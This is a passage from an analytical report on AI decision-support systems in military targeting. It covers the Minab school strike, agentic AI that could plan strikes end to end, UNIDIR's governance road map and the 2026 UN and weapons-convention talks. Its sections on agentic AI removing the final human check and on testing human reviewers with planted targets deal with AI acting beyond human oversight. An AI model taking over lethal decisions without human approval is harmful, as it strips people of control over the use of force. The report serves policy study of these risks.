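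A mistaken strike is not automatically unlawful, because the law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. A good deal was available in Minab, including commercial satellite images from 2018 that, according to 凤凰网, showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument would hold even if a clerk had kept the list on paper. AI strengthens it in one respect, because software that can sift such images in seconds makes more checks feasible.

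### The humanitarian case for AI-DSS

Supporters of AI-DSS start from the same point: people make terrible mistakes in war, often because they lack information that someone else on their own side has. In its submission, UNIDIR suggests that AI could use a weapon's blast radius, population density and the time of day to better estimate civilian harm, then propose tactics that put fewer people at risk. AI could also detect threats sooner, which would give a commander more time to decide.

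Albergotti applies this argument to Minab. An internet search or a scan of Iranian business listings would have turned up the school. Computer vision can compare old and new satellite images to find a new wall or entrance. Reviewers could have requested such a comparison, but only if they had noticed something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone did. On this account, the army used too little AI on its old, fixed targets because it had designed most of its tools to find unknown or moving ones. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

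This is a serious argument, but Minab supports the opposite one about as well. The school was easy to find for anyone who looked, so AI could have prevented that mistake. But this is only one case, and journalists worked that out after they knew where the mistake was. A system that searched thousands of sites for signs of civilian life would also raise false alarms, and hurried staff might learn to dismiss them.

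Albergotti also compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have horrific accidents but far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. The comparison is weaker than it looks because researchers can count crashes per mile for self-driving cars and human drivers, but nobody has published an equivalent figure for strikes with and without an AI-DSS. Unlike self-driving cars, military systems also face adversaries who try to deceive them. In one of the few public measurements, Pentagon data reported in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. The software has probably improved since then.

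Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, takes a position between the two camps. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing routines can repeat that error faster. He thinks AI tools could help prevent such casualties, but armed forces rarely ask for features that do this, so they don't get them. They cannot know whether AI is making things better or worse unless they assess the results of their strikes.

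The strongest evidence in favour of AI-DSS concerns speed, and it comes mainly from their users. Two people familiar with Maven told The Washington Post that it had reduced Iran's ability to strike back, which presumably protected American forces and their allies. Whether civilians benefit depends on how an army uses the time it saves. It could check each target more carefully, but in Iran the American military seems to have used the time largely for more targets. The total reached 13,000 within a month, and by July Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

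### When software acts as well as advises

In November 2026 UNIDIR turned to agentic AI, a newer kind of software. UNIDIR's *Agentic AI and International Security* (2026) examines what agentic AI can do, the risks it poses to peace and possible safeguards. Agentic AI pursues a goal and acts to reach it without a human instruction at every step, according to *From intelligence to agency* (2025), Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's account of an event held jointly with UNIDIR. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, describe a move from a passive, supportive tool to an "active executor" that can increasingly choose a course of action and carry it out for its user.

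In the invented strike on the warehouse, an AI-DSS nominated the building and people did the rest. An agent could detect the lorries, send a drone for a closer look, estimate the casualties, draft the legal assessment and reserve an aircraft, then give the commander a finished plan. Each step would depend on the one before, so early mistakes would carry through. If each of the five steps had a 95 percent chance of being right, and errors were independent, the whole plan would be right only 77 percent of the time. The commander would also find the plan harder to question, because the drone footage and the legal assessment would seem to confirm the nomination even though the same agent had produced all three.

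If the agent could also order the attack, the last human check would disappear. In the earlier example, all 100 mistakes would then get through, instead of 50 with a careful reviewer or 90 with a careless one. If each mistake kills one person, handing over the decision would cause 50 more deaths in an army that reviews targets properly. It would cause only 10 more in an army that already approves almost everything, so that army would have little reason to notice the change.

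An agent that prepares an attack but leaves the final order to a person does not fit the existing categories well. It does more than advise, so it is not simply an AI-DSS, and it is not an autonomous weapon because it does not attack. Anthropic forbids the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, but a ban or treaty with that scope might not cover such an agent.

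## Proposals, UN talks and critics, 2025 to 2026

The 2025 policy note by UNIDIR researchers on the risks of military AI ends with a ten-step road map. The road map shows in some detail what governing military AI beyond weapons might involve, though it does not state Geiß's position.

### A road map in ten steps

| Who should act | Step | What it could mean for an AI-DSS |
|---|---|---|
| UN member states | 1. Set up a UN process on military AI | Principles and voluntary norms, if states choose to include AI-DSS |
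| Regional bodies and groups of states | 2. Use regional organisations and dialogues | Local guidelines and shared good practice |
| Regional organisations in partnership | 3. Start dialogues between regions | Little direct effect |
| National governments | 4. Adopt a national strategy | A public statement of which uses to pursue or avoid |
| National governments | 5. Create governance bodies and reviews | A risk assessment before purchase and a legal review before use |
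| Governments and defence organisations | 6. Ensure transparency and accountability | Detailed logs, incident reports and investigations |
| Defence organisations and regulators | 7. Improve data | Procedures to verify and update the data behind a recommendation |
| Defence organisations and contractors | 8. Manage systems from design to retirement | Testing, monitoring during use and a way to override the system |
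| Defence organisations and decision-makers, with companies and educators | 9. Train people | Practice in realistic exercises, and knowledge of the test results |
| Defence organisations and military leaders | 10. Revise operational guidelines | Procedures and rules of engagement for acting on recommendations |

No step deals with AI-DSS alone, but the researchers count decision aids for commanders as military AI, so every step could apply to them. Steps 5 to 10 would have the most effect because they concern how an armed force buys, tests and uses a system.

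In Step 5, the researchers propose that governments review the legality of AI-enabled capabilities much as they review weapons, possibly once during development and again before deployment. A state could start doing this without first settling whether its software counts as a weapon or whether Article 36 covers AI-DSS.

Several steps address what reportedly went wrong in Minab, though the researchers wrote them before the war with Iran. Step 7 calls for procedures to verify and update data, and outdated data reportedly led to the strike on the school. Step 6 calls for governments to include technical experts in accident investigations and publish the findings when possible, which the Pentagon had not done for Minab by late November.

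Step 9 addresses automation bias most directly. Soldiers would practise with a system in exercises, including ones in which an enemy tries to disrupt it, and would learn how it had performed in tests. This is much more training than a short introductory course, which Horowitz and Kahn's results give reason to worry about. The researchers do not say how much training is enough.

The road map sets no minimum time for reviewing a target and no error rate above which an army should stop using a system. An army could follow all ten steps and still give each reviewer 20 seconds per target, as long as its procedures allowed it. Such limits would naturally go in step 10. Geiß warned in 2016 that duties to reduce risk would mean little until somebody spelled them out, and the road map does so only partly.

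Under Step 1, the most ambitious, UN members would set up a regular process, agree on core principles and later develop these into voluntary norms, perhaps as a code of conduct. They could also exchange information, give notice of exercises that involve AI, and report accidents and near misses. The researchers took the UN's programme on small arms as a model because it combines a political agreement with a more technical instrument on tracing. They left room for binding treaties on particular uses, and thought general norms might help those negotiations by keeping them from becoming too broad.

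### What UNIDIR built, and who paid for it

Under Geiß, UNIDIR has also set up forums to discuss such proposals. With Microsoft, it runs the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, which brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society. In March 2025, UNIDIR held the first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in Geneva. Guterres, who opposes leaving life-and-death decisions to algorithms, sent the conference a message.

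In January 2026 UNIDIR put online its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a page describing a voluntary guideline for companies. The guideline was apparently still unfinished in October, when Geiß told reporters that the institute was developing it and would consult defence firms, software developers and investors that week, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). He argued that companies' design decisions determine whether military AI is reliable and can operate lawfully. This is particularly true of AI-DSS, because an officer with a few seconds to read a recommendation cannot make up for a developer's poor choice of what to show on the screen.

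The Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, launched on 17 June 2026, brings together all of UNIDIR's work on AI. Persi Paoli told UNIDIR that the centre would study agentic AI and the spread of military AI, and produce a lexicon and guidance for governments. UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026), published in September, looks for lessons for military AI in the norms that states have developed for cyberspace, which could help with step 1. Its *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026), published in October, addresses step 4. Geiß also announced a forum on military AI in October, but ABC News reported that he was vague about what it would do.

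Microsoft helped fund the UNIDIR programme that produced both Grand-Clément's 2023 study and the road map. The company sells software and cloud computing to armed forces, so it has a stake in the rules the institute discusses. UNIDIR discloses the funding, and nothing in either text suggests that Microsoft chose the conclusions. Rules confined to weapons would not cover most of Microsoft's products, yet Grand-Clément argued for looking beyond weapons. But Microsoft also has an interest in voluntary guidelines, which burden a supplier less than legal liability or a ban.

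The Netherlands and South Korea also fund the same programme, and they lead the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI. According to Geiß, all five major nuclear powers have contributed to the Centre. With so many funders, none can easily dictate the results, but an institute that depends on them has reason to prefer proposals that none will reject outright. The road map could still be right, but the preference for voluntary norms may reflect what governments will accept as much as what would protect civilians.

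### The UN exchanges of June 2026

The General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/58 in December 2025, which led to informal exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), they were the first such gathering under UN auspices.

This time decision support was on the agenda. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists a session on the deployment and use of AI that was to cover "both decision-support systems and the use of force". Its speakers were an ICRC legal adviser and Ingvild Bode, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark. The organisers asked what supervision, override mechanisms or checks people need when AI contributes to decisions with strategic implications, and how work on human control in the weapons talks could help.

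Klare reports that participants discussed applications including Maven's use in Iran and systems that recommend courses of action to commanders. Many of them said that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement, and so increase the risk of escalation and unnecessary civilian deaths.

An earlier session dealt with terminology, including what "military domain" means. The definition matters because, as the road map points out, soldiers in some countries help the police or guard borders. IHL applies only in armed conflict, so rules based on IHL alone would not cover an AI-DSS that picks out suspects at a peaceful border.

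The speakers included people from Microsoft, a Turkish defence company, an Indian drone maker, Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy. The United States did not attend, so delegates could not question a government whose forces had used Maven against thousands of targets a few months before.

States did not agree on a response. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure, but most participants thought further consultations would be useful. The agenda allowed one hour for proposed rules and lists UNIDIR's Persi Paoli as the only introductory speaker, which gives UNIDIR some influence over which proposals diplomats hear first.

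Outside the UN, 35 states signed the declaration at the 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña. In the First Committee, 171 states supported a third resolution on military AI on 30 October (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). This suggests that governments are more willing to vote for talks than to sign a declaration, although the comparison is rough because not every UN member attended the summit. The new resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, which is close to the regular UN process in step 1, although a dialogue need not produce any norms.

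### A moratorium on technical thresholds

In a lecture at Tsinghua University on 30 June, Geiß conceded that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current political climate (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). But he thought countries broadly agreed on three principles: IHL must apply to AI weapons, humans must keep control over the use of force, and AI must stay out of nuclear command and control.

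Of the principles, human control applies most obviously to everyday AI-DSS, but it is also the vaguest. The commander in the warehouse example formally controlled the strike, yet two governments that endorse the principle could disagree about whether he followed it.

Geiß then suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. He said he wished the United States and China would take this up. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army who spoke at the same event, also wanted the two countries to lead on rules rather than wait for Europe.

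Geiß left the thresholds to scientists, so anyone applying the idea to AI-DSS has to propose some. One candidate is the capability of the underlying model, measured by tests or by the computing power used to train it. This suits decision support poorly, because such a limit would affect far more than armies and would not address old data or hurried staff. Maven, for example, drew partly on Claude, which also has many civilian uses.

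The two governments could instead restrict what the software does. They might ban it from nominating people as targets, or from taking a target from detection to attack without a person's approval at each stage. Lawyers could probably define such a limit, but inspectors would struggle to check it. Satellites can't photograph a program's recommendations as they can a missile silo, so inspectors would need access to classified systems. Even then, a software update could add the banned function after they left.

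A threshold could also apply to the people who review the recommendations. For example, scientists might set a minimum share of the software's mistakes that reviewers must catch. Ordinary records do not show this share. If reviewers reject 10 of 1,000 recommendations, and all 10 were wrong, they may have caught every mistake the software made, or they may have caught 10 out of 100 and missed the other 90.

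An army could measure how often reviewers catch false recommendations by secretly planting some. If reviewers caught 45 out of 50, the estimated catch rate would be 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 79 to 96 percent, which is precise enough to expose a careless unit. The army would need a very reliable way to remove the planted targets before anyone attacked them. A rival government would also have to trust the army's account of its own test, and reviewers who suspected a test might take more care than they would in a war.

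Scientists could therefore define a threshold for decision support, but rivals would find it hard to verify. Geiß acknowledged part of the difficulty in October, when he told reporters that AI was spreading into early warning, information gathering and reconnaissance, and that it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

An unverified promise might still have some value. According to UNIDIR's researchers, several nuclear powers say they do not intend to use AI in decisions about nuclear weapons, and outsiders cannot readily check this either. But those states have their own reasons to keep tight control of nuclear weapons, whereas an army that gave up fast targeting would lose something it uses every day in a war. Reporting accidents and near misses, as UNIDIR's researchers suggest, would be a smaller commitment for both sides. In October, Geiß pointed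 to a recent proposal for an American-Chinese alert system on AI safety, which is closer to such reporting than to a moratorium.

### Binding rules or coordination

Some critics want much more. Human Rights Watch has called for a moratorium, and Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, also thinks current efforts fall short. A complete pause on AI in targeting would avoid having to choose a threshold, but it would still be difficult to verify. Depending on its wording, it might also stop armies from using AI to check whether a building on an old target list is now a school.

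Other researchers argue that talk of "responsible AI" is displacing binding arms control. The phrase implies that military AI is acceptable if armies use it well, and a government that has signed a set of principles can point to them when someone proposes a ban. The American record lends this argument some support, since the State Department's voluntary declaration on responsible military AI did not prevent the hurried targeting reported in Iran.

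But states' positions show little sign of displacement. About 100 countries still wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported even more votes for further action in the General Assembly. There was also no binding arms control on AI-DSS to displace. The stronger version of the complaint is that voluntary principles may keep such rules from ever developing.

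Some governments, however, say existing IHL is sufficient if armies take proper measures to comply with it. They could argue this more convincingly by explaining how long their officers spend on each target and how they test whether officers notice mistakes.

Geiß puts coordination first. "The goal is not a single, unified framework", he told UNIDIR in June 2026. He was answering a question about fragmented governance rather than these critics. He wanted better coordination, stronger capacity and more informed dialogue, because people in different fields were working on AI governance separately. He has a point about the number of venues. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, treat the recent UN discussions as one more forum for a subject that already had several.

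Coordination can help a government that wants to use AI-DSS carefully but does not know how, though it has much less effect on one that stays out of it or would rather strike more targets than be careful. Geiß's aims for military AI are more modest than in 2015, when he wanted a ban on completely autonomous lethal weapons. World politics, or his position as director of an institute that serves all UN members, may explain this as much as any change of mind.

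### The weapons talks in November 2026

The states in the weapons talks met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres urged them to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The states agreed only to hold further discussions to develop new rules within two years, and left open whether the rules would be binding.

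The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed the demand for binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The Convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a few opponents can block what a large majority wants. Some observers and former military officials therefore think states should be ready to consider a separate process. The conference's Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that favours new law found it "disappointing but could have been much worse". The talks now have a deadline, so "dead end" is too strong a description, but they may produce nothing binding.

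The result does not directly apply to AI-DSS, because the talks still concern only weapons. It could affect them indirectly if the new rules specify what a person must know, and how much time the person must have, before an attack counts as under human control. States could then apply the same standard to officers who act on an AI-DSS's recommendations.

Rules that merely require a person to approve each attack could have the opposite of their intended effect. An army could comply by having an officer spend a few seconds on each target before the weapon fires. The system would then count as an AI decision-support system and fall outside the rules, even if the officer approved almost everything.
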